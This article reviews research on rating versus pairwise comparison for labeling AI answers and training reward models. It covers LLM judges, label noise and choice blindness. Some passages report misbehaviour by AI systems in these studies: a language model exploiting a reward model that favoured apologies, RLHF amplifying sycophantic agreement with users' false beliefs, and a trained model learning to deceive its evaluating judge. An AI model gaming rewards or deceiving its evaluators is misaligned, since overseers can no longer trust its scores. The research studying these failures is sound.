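Comparing produced fewer errors in all seven tasks in the 2014 version and in six of them in the 2015 version, where its most striking advantage, for city distances, shrank from 29 percentage points to 3. In the five tasks with right answers, the error rates for comparing are identical in both versions, so the later one is probably a reanalysis of the same data, and its figures are safer to use. In that version, the advantage for circles and piano notes remains, but most of the others are small.

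Comparing was also faster in every task. In the 2015 version, workers who compared items took 44% to 73% as long as workers who scored them. But the comparison form presented the questions in pairs. If each item appeared in only one pair, the workers who compared gave half as many answers, and each comparison took 0.9 to 1.5 times as long as each score. The time saved would then come mainly from giving fewer answers.

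### Why ordering the scores doesn't recover the advantage

Scores seem to contain all the information that comparisons do, because two scores determine an order but can't be recovered from it. Under a theorem called the data-processing inequality, processing data can't add information to it, so an analyst might expect comparisons never to beat the scores.

But if Shah and colleagues are right that people don't compare items by scoring each one first, the theorem doesn't apply. A direct comparison is then a new measurement, and its errors may be smaller. For example, someone can see which of two circles is larger without knowing what percentage of a box each one fills.

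The extra errors from ratings in these tasks must come from within a worker's own scores, for example from rounding or from the difficulty of putting a number on an area or a pitch. Private scales can't explain them, because each converted choice used two scores from the same worker, so a constant offset cancelled. If all the pairs of circles had been equally hard, the error rates of 6% and 17% would mean that the difference between two scores was about 1.6 times as noisy as a direct comparison.

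Comparison helped little with judging spelling, perhaps because workers still have to look for the mistakes in both paragraphs. If so, comparison should help most with AI answers when labelers can see which one is better but can't say how good it is, and least when most of the work is checking each answer, as with a long proof.

### When one comparison is worth more than two scores

Comparisons are the better choice only if they reduce error enough to offset the information lost by recording only which item won. If errors are normally distributed and two items are very close in quality, knowing only the winner keeps 2/π, or about 64%, of the information that the full difference gives about the gap between them. A comparison therefore matches a pair of scores if its noise is about 80% as large as the noise in the difference between those scores.

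A win gives less information when the gap is wider, because nearly every comparison gives the expected result. If people pick the better item 94% of the time, as they did with the circles, a win keeps only about 25% of the information. Comparisons are therefore most efficient for estimating small gaps. A developer who only wants to know which item is better doesn't need the size of the gap, so the lower error rate is enough reason to use comparisons.

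Shah and colleagues derive a general condition for estimating the quality of many items at once. Let $\sigma$ be the noise in a comparison and $\sigma_c$ the noise in a score, and let the developer collect the same number of each. Comparing gives the lower worst-case error if

$$b_u\,\sigma^2 < \sigma_c^2$$

and scoring does if

$$b_\ell\,\sigma^2 > \sigma_c^2$$

The constants $b_u$ and $b_\ell$ depend on the noise in the comparisons and the range of quality, but not on the number of items or judgments. Collecting more data of both kinds therefore doesn't change which format is better.

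The condition leaves most real cases undecided because the two constants are far apart. With the values in the 2014 version, comparisons are certain to be more accurate only if the noise in a score is at least nine times the noise in a comparison. The researchers also give more useful, practical advice, which is to try both formats on a few questions with known answers and measure the errors.

They also pooled the answers of five workers to estimate the items' true values in three of the tasks. Comparisons had a lower squared error than scoring on distances (0.168 against 0.330) and piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). Scoring had a slightly lower error on spelling (0.350 against 0.358), but that difference could easily be chance. Comparisons ordered the items more accurately in all three tasks.

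The result for distances is doubtful. The pooled scores put about 46% of pairs in the wrong order, almost the same as the error rate for individual workers in the 2014 version. The 2015 version changed that individual rate to 20% but left the pooled results the same, so the pooled results may still reflect whatever was wrong with the earlier figure.

### When an LLM judge gives both answers the same score

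For LLM judges, the strongest recent evidence for comparison concerns ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used Llama models' answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5 scored each answer alone from 0 to 100, and separately compared 7,000 pairs of answers to the same prompt, with ties allowed. When scoring answers alone, GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores.

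| Measure | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Same, with ties as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Share of the possible gain | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The first agreement row covers only pairs where the judge and the reference both had a preference. The last row shows the judge's improvement over choosing at random, as a share of the improvement from always choosing the better answer. About 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which makes both columns look better than they would for ordinary pairs.

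In 3,662 pairs, the absolute scores tied but the reference ranked one item higher. The pairwise comparison picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and agreed with the reference 78.5% of the time. Agreement rose from 66.3% where the reference scores were close to 94.1% where they were far apart. Random picks would have agreed about half the time, whatever the gap.

However, the labels Landesberg used as a reference came with the data and may not represent human opinion. For what appears to be the same data set, Landesberg and Narayan describe the labels as GPT-5's own scores for single answers. The 78.5% would then mean that GPT-5's comparisons predict scores it gave on another occasion. That is still evidence that the comparisons aren't invented, but if GPT-5 overvalues long answers in both formats, its comparisons and scores will agree because of that shared bias.

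The usual check on separate scores, their correlation with a reference across all prompts, can also hide how poorly they rank answers to the same prompt. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference across all prompts, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because 74% of the variation in the scores was between prompts. The scores mostly reflected which prompts tended to get good answers, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to one prompt. Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes that variation.

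Landesberg's other tests are less favourable to comparison. In one, the judge had to find the best of four answers, either by scoring each or by comparing all six pairs. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini achieved 26.2% of the possible gain by scoring and 12.3% by comparing. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 achieved 79.8% by scoring and 68.6% by comparing. Comparing also used more than twice as many tokens as scoring.

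These samples are small, but they show that the gain on pairs doesn't necessarily carry over to larger sets. GPT-5's 79.8% is also far above the 21.0% the judge achieved by scoring in the main best-of-four test. The result evidently depends heavily on the prompts and set-up, so the figures in the table may not apply to another judge.

Averaging repeated scores also reduces ties. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores for each answer reduced ties for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Scoring each answer once, then rescoring only the top two when their scores were close, kept most of that gain with 7.7 calls to the judge per prompt instead of 20.

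### Telling real differences from invented ones

Landesberg's results seem to contradict the formatting test by Tripathi and colleagues because the two used different kinds of pairs. Tripathi and colleagues designed their answers to be equal, so almost any win in a comparison counted as a mistake. In Landesberg's data, the reference had a preference in about seven out of eight pairs with tied scores, so a judge that always picked a winner could choose the preferred answer in most of them.

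Suppose a judge gives tied scores on 100 pairs of answers, and that when one answer is better, a direct comparison picks it 78.5% of the time. If 90 of the pairs really differ, comparing gets about 26 more of them right than tossing a coin would, but it also produces 10 meaningless wins between equally good answers. If only 10 pairs differ, comparing gets about 3 more right and produces 90 meaningless wins. Those wins are harmless if the developer only needs to choose an answer to show, because either will do, but they can do harm as training data if the judge consistently chose the more confident answer.

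Comparison also helps only if the visible difference between answers is one that the criterion covers. Landesberg's ordinary answers came from models of different sizes and with different prompts, so differences in substance may have been easier to find among them than in a test whose answers differed mainly in style.

Breaking ties isn't an improvement in itself. When Landesberg adjusted five judges' scores using the length of each answer, fewer answers tied, and the judges' choices captured 2.6 percentage points more of the possible gain. But when the adjusted scores favoured one answer, they were right 3.7 percentage points less often than the unadjusted scores. A developer can check for this by mixing in some pairs known to be equal and some known to differ, and counting how often the judge picks a winner in each group.

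### Comparative judgement in schools

Since the 1990s, education researchers, notably Alastair Pollitt in Britain, have applied Thurstone's method on a larger scale to the long-standing problem of strict and lenient markers. In comparative judgement, teachers see two pieces of work and choose the better one, without giving marks. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to many teachers' choices then places the work on a scale. A strict marker and a lenient one can choose the same essay even if they would grade it differently.

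The results are usually reliable. Reliability here means the share of the variation in the fitted scores that isn't due to error:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of scores} - \text{average error variance}}{\text{variance of scores}}$$

In a 2019 meta-analysis of 49 such assessments, San Verhavert and colleagues found that a reliability of 0.70 required 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and 0.90 required 26 to 37. A typical AI answer receives only one comparison, so developers can't assume their labels are as reliable as a school's.

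To save work, some systems pair pieces with similar scores so far, since comparing pieces of very different quality gives little information. Studies using Pollitt's adaptive version often reported reliabilities above 0.9. In simulations published in 2015, Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment showed that adaptive pairing inflates this figure, and in 2019 he and Sylvia Vitello found the same with real judges.

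Suppose, as an extreme case, that judges compare eight equally good essays by tossing a coin. The first round produces four winners and four losers. If the system then pairs winners only with winners and losers only with losers, the first-round results remain the only link between the two groups, and the winners won all of them. The fit therefore places the winners far above the losers. The formula counts this spread as real variation, so the reliability looks high. With random pairing, later comparisons between the groups would soon show that the first round was luck.

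A safer check is to have two separate groups of judges compare the same work and see whether their scales agree. A reliable scale can still measure the wrong thing. If every teacher prefers neat handwriting, both groups will favor the neat essays, and their scales will agree closely.

### Forced choice as a remedy for response styles

People also differ in how they use questionnaire scales. Some agree with almost any statement, some use only the ends of the scale, and others stay near the middle. Psychologists call these habits response styles. They can make two people with the same personality look different and make unrelated traits look related.

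Forced-choice questionnaires make these habits harder to express, because even someone who agrees with every statement has to choose between them. Test designers also try to match statements that sound equally attractive, so that a job applicant can't just choose the flattering one. However, the resulting ipsative scores don't show the absolute level of each trait, which makes them hard to compare between people.

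In 2017 Anna Brown, Ilke Inceoglu and Yin Lin compared the two formats using workplace assessments of 922 managers by the managers themselves, their bosses, colleagues and subordinates. With ratings, even competencies that should be largely unrelated were strongly correlated, as one would expect from a halo effect. Forced choice, analysed with the Thurstonian model, gave more meaningful results, but so did ratings once the researchers estimated and removed the shared bias. The two methods were then about equally valid, though raters agreed slightly more with forced choice.

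That correction was possible because each person had rated many competencies, which revealed their rating habits. A labeler who has scored only a few AI answers provides much less data for estimating their offset, but a comparison removes the offset without requiring an estimate.

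## What reaches the reward model and the trained system

Comparing two answers keeps a labeler's strictness out of the data but lets other errors in. Some of these average out over thousands of labels. Others become part of what the reward model rewards, and training the language model amplifies their effects.

### Errors that average out and errors that stay

Suppose labelers sometimes click the wrong button, which reverses a random share $\varepsilon$ of the labels. An answer that should win with probability $P$ then wins with probability

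$$P' = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P)$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, an answer that should win 73% of the time wins 68% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry fit estimates the gap as 0.78 instead of 1. A gap of 3 shrinks to 1.8. The reward model underestimates every gap, and large gaps most, but with enough labels it still ranks the answers correctly. Best-of-n therefore picks the same answer as it would if $\varepsilon$ were 0. Under a KL penalty, smaller gaps weaken training, but a developer can largely offset this by lowering the penalty. Balanced order effects also shrink the gaps without changing the ranking.

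A consistent preference for a surface feature behaves differently. Let $q$ be an answer's quality and $s$ its score on the feature, such as how confident it sounds, and suppose labelers give the feature a weight of $w$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[(q_A - q_B) + w(s_A - s_B)]}}$$

This is an ordinary Bradley–Terry model in which each answer's hidden score is $q + ws$. A reward model can fit it perfectly, and more labels only make its estimate of $w$ more precise. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons from the same labelers won't reveal the problem, because a reward model that gives $s$ the same weight they do predicts their choices best.

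If labelers add $ws$ to every rating, a model trained on the ratings also learns $q + ws$, so ratings reduce the distortion only if $w$ is larger when labelers compare. Tripathi and colleagues' rewrites reversed far more comparisons than ratings, which suggests that $w$ is larger in comparisons for some LLM judges but doesn't give its value.

### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Suppose a language model writes 64 answers to a prompt. Their quality, $q$, and surface feature, $s$, are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The developer keeps the answer with the highest reward, $q + ws$.

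The highest of 64 draws from such a curve averages 2.34. The reward has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+w^2}$, so the winning reward averages 2.34 times that. Quality accounts for a share $1/(1+w^2)$ of the winning reward, which gives

$$E[q] = \frac{2.34}{\sqrt{1+w^2}} \qquad E[s] = \frac{2.34\,w}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}$$

The last column of the table shows how often the reward puts the better of two random answers first.

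| Weight on the surface feature | Gain in quality | Gain in the surface feature | Better answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.34 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 2.30 | 0.46 | 94% |
| 0.6 | 2.01 | 1.21 | 83% |
| 1 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 75% |

Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.6 reduces the gain in quality by an eighth and multiplies the gain in the surface feature by more than two and a half. The developer still gets much better answers than average, but they sound noticeably more confident. Whether that matters depends on the feature. If each unit of confidence does half a unit of harm, for example because readers trust wrong answers more, the net gain falls from 2.07 to 1.41.

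Random error in the reward can reduce the quality gain just as much, to 2.01 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6. But this noise doesn't push the answers in any particular direction, and collecting more labels reduces it.

In this example, generating more answers raises the surface gain and the quality gain in the same proportion, so quality never falls. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty produces the same ratio between them. Real training can go worse because the relationship between quality and the surface feature can change. In the labeled data, long answers may be better because they explain more, but a language model that learns to pad its answers makes them longer without explaining more. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a true part and a spurious part, much as above, and gives an example in which RLHF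 lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward predicted acceptability well in the training data.

Researchers have found reward models making such mistakes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a long, many-step answer to a mathematics problem that reached the 99.8th percentile of reward although its result was wrong. It warns that reward models can reward length as if it were quality, especially when n is large and more elaborate answers are available. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies, which the language model exploited until training collapsed. Neither case shows that pairwise comparison caused the mistake.

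### Which way training pushes a behaviour

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result that doesn't need normal curves. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Let $g$ be 1 if an answer does this and 0 if it doesn't. With a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, ideal training changes the rate of agreement by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\,e^{r/\lambda}\big)}{E_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\lambda}\big]}$$

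where both terms describe answers from the reference model. Agreement therefore rises if agreeing answers tend to have a higher value of $e^{r/\lambda}$. When training is weak, this just means a higher average reward. When it is strong, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough, even if most of them score poorly. If the reference model never agrees with the false belief, training can't amplify the habit.

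The researchers also show that this bias can enter the reward only through pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer. Even if labelers prefer the agreeing answer in most of those pairs, the reward may not favour agreement on average, because Bradley–Terry gives a lot of weight to the few pairs where labelers reject agreement almost unanimously.

To measure how common the bias is, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, a language model using best-of-n agreed more often as n grew, and on the others it agreed less often. The theorem about training takes the reward as given, so it would apply equally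 to a reward learned from ratings.

### Why some inconsistent judges rank well

A judge can be very inconsistent and still produce a good ranking. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that order flips and intransitivity are poor measures of a judge's quality because they occur mostly on close pairs. If two texts are 0.1 points apart on the Bradley–Terry scale, the better one should win only 52% of the time, so a wrong verdict is very weak evidence against the right ranking. If they are 3 points apart, the right verdict is 20 times as likely as the wrong one, and a mistake can seriously distort the ranking.

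In a simulation, all the judges agreed with human choices on exactly 60% of pairs but erred on different pairs. Judges that erred more on pairs far apart in the human ranking recovered that ranking much less accurately.

They then tested six small models, including GPT-5.4-mini, on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability and 200 student essays with human grades. Each model compared pairs in both orders. The table shows how well several measures of consistency predicted how closely a model's ranking matched the human one.

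| Measure | Correlation with ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same verdict in both orders, all pairs | 0.56 |
| Same, closest pairs | 0.25 |
| Same, most distant pairs | 0.90 |
| Share of intransitive triples | −0.61 |

Gemma-3-4B is the extreme case, giving the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of pairs of readability texts, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings had almost the same correlation with the teachers' ranking, 0.68 and 0.69. When Gemma's two verdicts on a pair conflicted, it had nearly always chosen whichever text came first. Showing both orders turned those conflicts into ties, and the remaining verdicts were enough to recover a rough ranking.

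The correlations come from only 12 data points, one for each judge on each set of texts. Only the correlation of 0.90 is clearly different from zero, but those of 0.56 and −0.61 could also reflect real relationships that the study was too small to confirm. The result for distant pairs is more secure.

### When training makes most pairs close

A set of 200 school texts contains many pairs that are far apart in quality, but the pairs used in training are often close. In online DPO, for example, the model being trained writes both answers in every pair. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies this set-up and cautions that a judge's agreement with labels on a fixed set of stories doesn't show that its preferences will be reliable on the answers the model writes later. As the model improves, it makes fewer obvious mistakes, so two of its answers are likely to differ less in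 quality, though they can still differ as much as before in length or tone.

In the best-of-64 example, suppose the standard deviation of quality falls from 1 to 0.3 while the surface feature varies as before. A weight of 0.2 on the feature, which was almost harmless, now produces a gain of 0.58 in quality and 1.30 in the surface feature. With a weight of 0.6, the gains are 0.31 and 2.10. The labelers' taste for the feature hasn't changed, but it now determines most of the choices.

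A single wrong choice between two nearly equal answers has very little effect. But unlike random mistakes, mistakes that push in the same direction add up over thousands of training steps.

Brocai and Becker's reassurance therefore holds in training for random errors, including most order flips if the order is balanced, but not for a consistent preference. They say a judge that gets distant pairs right and uses length to settle close ones is much better than a judge that does the opposite. That is true for ranking texts, but if most training pairs are close, most of that judge's labels teach the reward model to prefer length. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve and tasks get harder.

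Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Chasing the Tail* that a reward model's mistakes about the best answers do far more harm in training than its mistakes about the worst, because training moves the language model towards the answers with the highest rewards. In their set-up, if a reward model reverses the order of the best 30% of answers, very strong training leads the language model to give answers near the 70th percentile. Reversing the order of the worst 30% has almost no effect.

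Reward models also seem to be least accurate on very good answers, where accuracy matters most. Zhang and colleagues found that rubric scores matched a judge's preferences on 66–70% of pairs written by a weak model but only 40–49% of pairs written by a stronger one. They counted ties as errors, so some of the drop probably comes from rubrics that gave two good answers the same score. Adding criteria that distinguish between very good answers raised agreement on the stronger model's pairs from 40% to as much as 49% and delayed the decline in quality during training.

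Switching to ratings may not help much when the two options are very close in quality. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) had LLM judges score, rank and compare the same moments from a simulated landing task, and found that accuracy was near chance in every format when two moments were nearly equal in value.

### Swapped choices and corrupted labels

People can fail to notice when their choice in a comparison is reversed. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online workers choose between pairs of AI answers. On four of each worker's 20 trials, Wu presented the rejected answer on the next page as the worker's choice and asked them to explain it. Workers failed to object to 91% of the 200 swaps. Psychologists call this choice blindness and had previously found it with photographs of faces.

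One worker had chosen an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. After the swap, the worker praised the other answer for its "specific and accurate information", although it described Lucifer as a planet. In 21% of swaps, the explanation likewise fitted the substituted answer. In another 34.5%, the explanation still fitted the original choice, so some workers remembered their reasons without noticing the swap.

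Wu's experiment shows that asking labelers to confirm or explain a choice is a poor check on it. The 91% figure doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because a labeling platform records the first click and nobody swaps the answers afterwards. Wu didn't run an equivalent test with ratings, so we don't know whether people would notice a changed score.

Fifteen LLM judges did better on average when Wu falsely told them they had chosen the other answer. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. But some relied on their own written reasons to reject it. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the claim in 1.5% of cases when it could see its reasons and in 52% when it could see only its choice.

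Wu then trained two small reward models on about 161,000 human comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random. For the smaller model, accuracy on clean test comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. It halved with about 16% of labels reversed for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one.

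Wu presents this as the usual accuracy test failing to detect corruption. Random flips would also be expected to produce this result, because they shrink the gaps but mostly preserve the order. But the corruption wasn't harmless, since reversing 10% of labels changed the smaller model's verdict on 11% of test pairs. Many of those changes must have cancelled out in the accuracy figure, because some corrected mistakes and others created them.

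Random flips should also weaken the rewards for quality and for length equally. In Wu's experiment, though, the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed. With 50% reversed, the labels contained no information, but the model still tended to rank longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. That preference presumably came from the network or the training method, and became more visible as the labels became less informative.

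In a further test, Wu used the corrupted models to pick the best of 64 answers and judged the picks with the uncorrupted model. The improvement over a random answer shrank as corruption increased, and disappeared when half the labels were wrong. Yet the scores that every corrupted model gave its own picks still rose with the number of answers. Such a rise isn't by itself a sign of progress, because the highest of 64 scores is usually above the highest of 8 even if the scores are random.

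One result conflicts directly with Brocai and Becker's argument. Wu reversed either the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in reward or the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close pairs did much more damage, changing the smaller model's verdict on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the clear pairs. This is surprising, because a Bradley–Terry fit should suffer more from mistakes on clear pairs. Part of the explanation may be that a small gap in reward sometimes means a reward model failed to detect an important difference in quality. The result makes it unsafe to assume that errors on close pairs do little harm in training.

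### Models trained on both formats

Few experiments train reward models on both ratings and comparisons of the same items, and fewer go on to train a language model. Bansal and colleagues ran the clearest one in 2023. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, dropping the ties. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca-7B answers to each of 553 new instructions. People judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003, using both ratings and comparisons.

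| How people judged the answers | Gain from ratings-trained selection | Gain from comparison-trained selection |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Ratings | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

The gains are increases in the win rate over a randomly chosen Alpaca answer, which won 33.9% of the human comparisons. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favours the model trained on the same format, but the evidence supports this only for comparisons. People who compared answers seemed to clearly favour comparison-trained selection, while the 0.7-point difference in the ratings is far too small to mean anything with 553 instructions.

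Even so, a developer who evaluated only with comparisons would have seen twice the benefit from comparison-trained selection, while one who evaluated only with ratings would have seen no difference. One possible reason is that comparisons favor features that stand out side by side, so a model that learned those features from comparisons also wins comparisons. Another is that comparison training improved the answers, but the ratings were too coarse to show it. The pattern persisted when the researchers converted the ratings to comparisons before training, so the difference in loss functions doesn't explain it.

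For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues matched the data more carefully, using human ratings and comparisons of the same answers. They trained Llama 3.1 70B as a reward model in several ways and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with a known better answer:

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
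| Ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

To account for the strength of each preference, Wang and colleagues multiplied the usual log-loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This weighting added 1.2 points. The difference between ratings and weighted comparisons was only 0.3 points and could easily be due to chance. They conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses everything the labelers recorded. Combining the formats helped a little more, though the combined model also learned from more labels.

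This doesn't settle whether comparison distorts the reward. The labelers saw both answers while rating them, so any effect of seeing a rival was present in both kinds of data. RewardBench also tests only which answer scores higher, so two reward models could get the same total while giving different weights to tone or length. These two models may differ in this way. On Chat-Hard, the part of the test that includes the deceptive LLMBar pairs, the ratings-trained model scored 84.2 and the winner-only model 80.3. But the winner-only model did better on reasoning questions, with 97.9 against 95.8.

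Wang and colleagues also used their best reward model to train a language model. The language model's score on Arena-Hard rose from 55.7 to 85.0, and its answers became 27% longer. On a test that corrects for length, its score still rose from 38.1 to 57.6, so longer answers probably don't account for the whole improvement.

Ratings may provide some of the benefit of comparisons. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study training the reward model to predict the difference between two ratings, much as Whitfill and Slocum do with prices. The subtraction cancels any effect of the prompt, but it can make the estimates noisier, especially if answers to the same prompt have similar features. Lee and colleagues prove that, for linear models, neither this method nor predicting each rating separately is always better. In earlier experiments, pairwise losses helped on some tasks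 and made no consistent difference on others. A study that compares a ratings-trained model with a comparison-trained one may therefore reflect the effects of the loss function as well as the judgments, unless it tests the two separately.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models using rewards from judges that either scored answers or compared them. A larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, labeled data for the judges and served as the standard for evaluation. With either format, judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first led to reward hacking, in which the reward kept rising while scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Judges that reasoned first led to high scores from gpt-oss-120b, but in the main experiment, which used scoring judges, the trained model got those scores by learning to deceive it. In this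 study, whether the judges reasoned first mattered more than which format they used.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) studies six kinds of feedback, including ratings and comparisons, but for sequences of actions rather than chatbot answers. None of these experiments had the same people rate answers alone and compare the same answers side by side, and then measured how much of each surface feature reached the trained model. That test would show whether comparison raises $w$.

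Whatever such a test would find, developers may still choose scores during training because comparisons take more computation. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares each answer with all its rivals, in both orders, and averages the results. Comparing each answer with only a few rivals takes less computation, but *Think Before You Score* (2026), a study of image generation, points out that the reward then depends on which rivals the developer picked. The study trains its reward model partly on comparisons, to help it tell which image is better, and then has it score each image alone when training the image generator.
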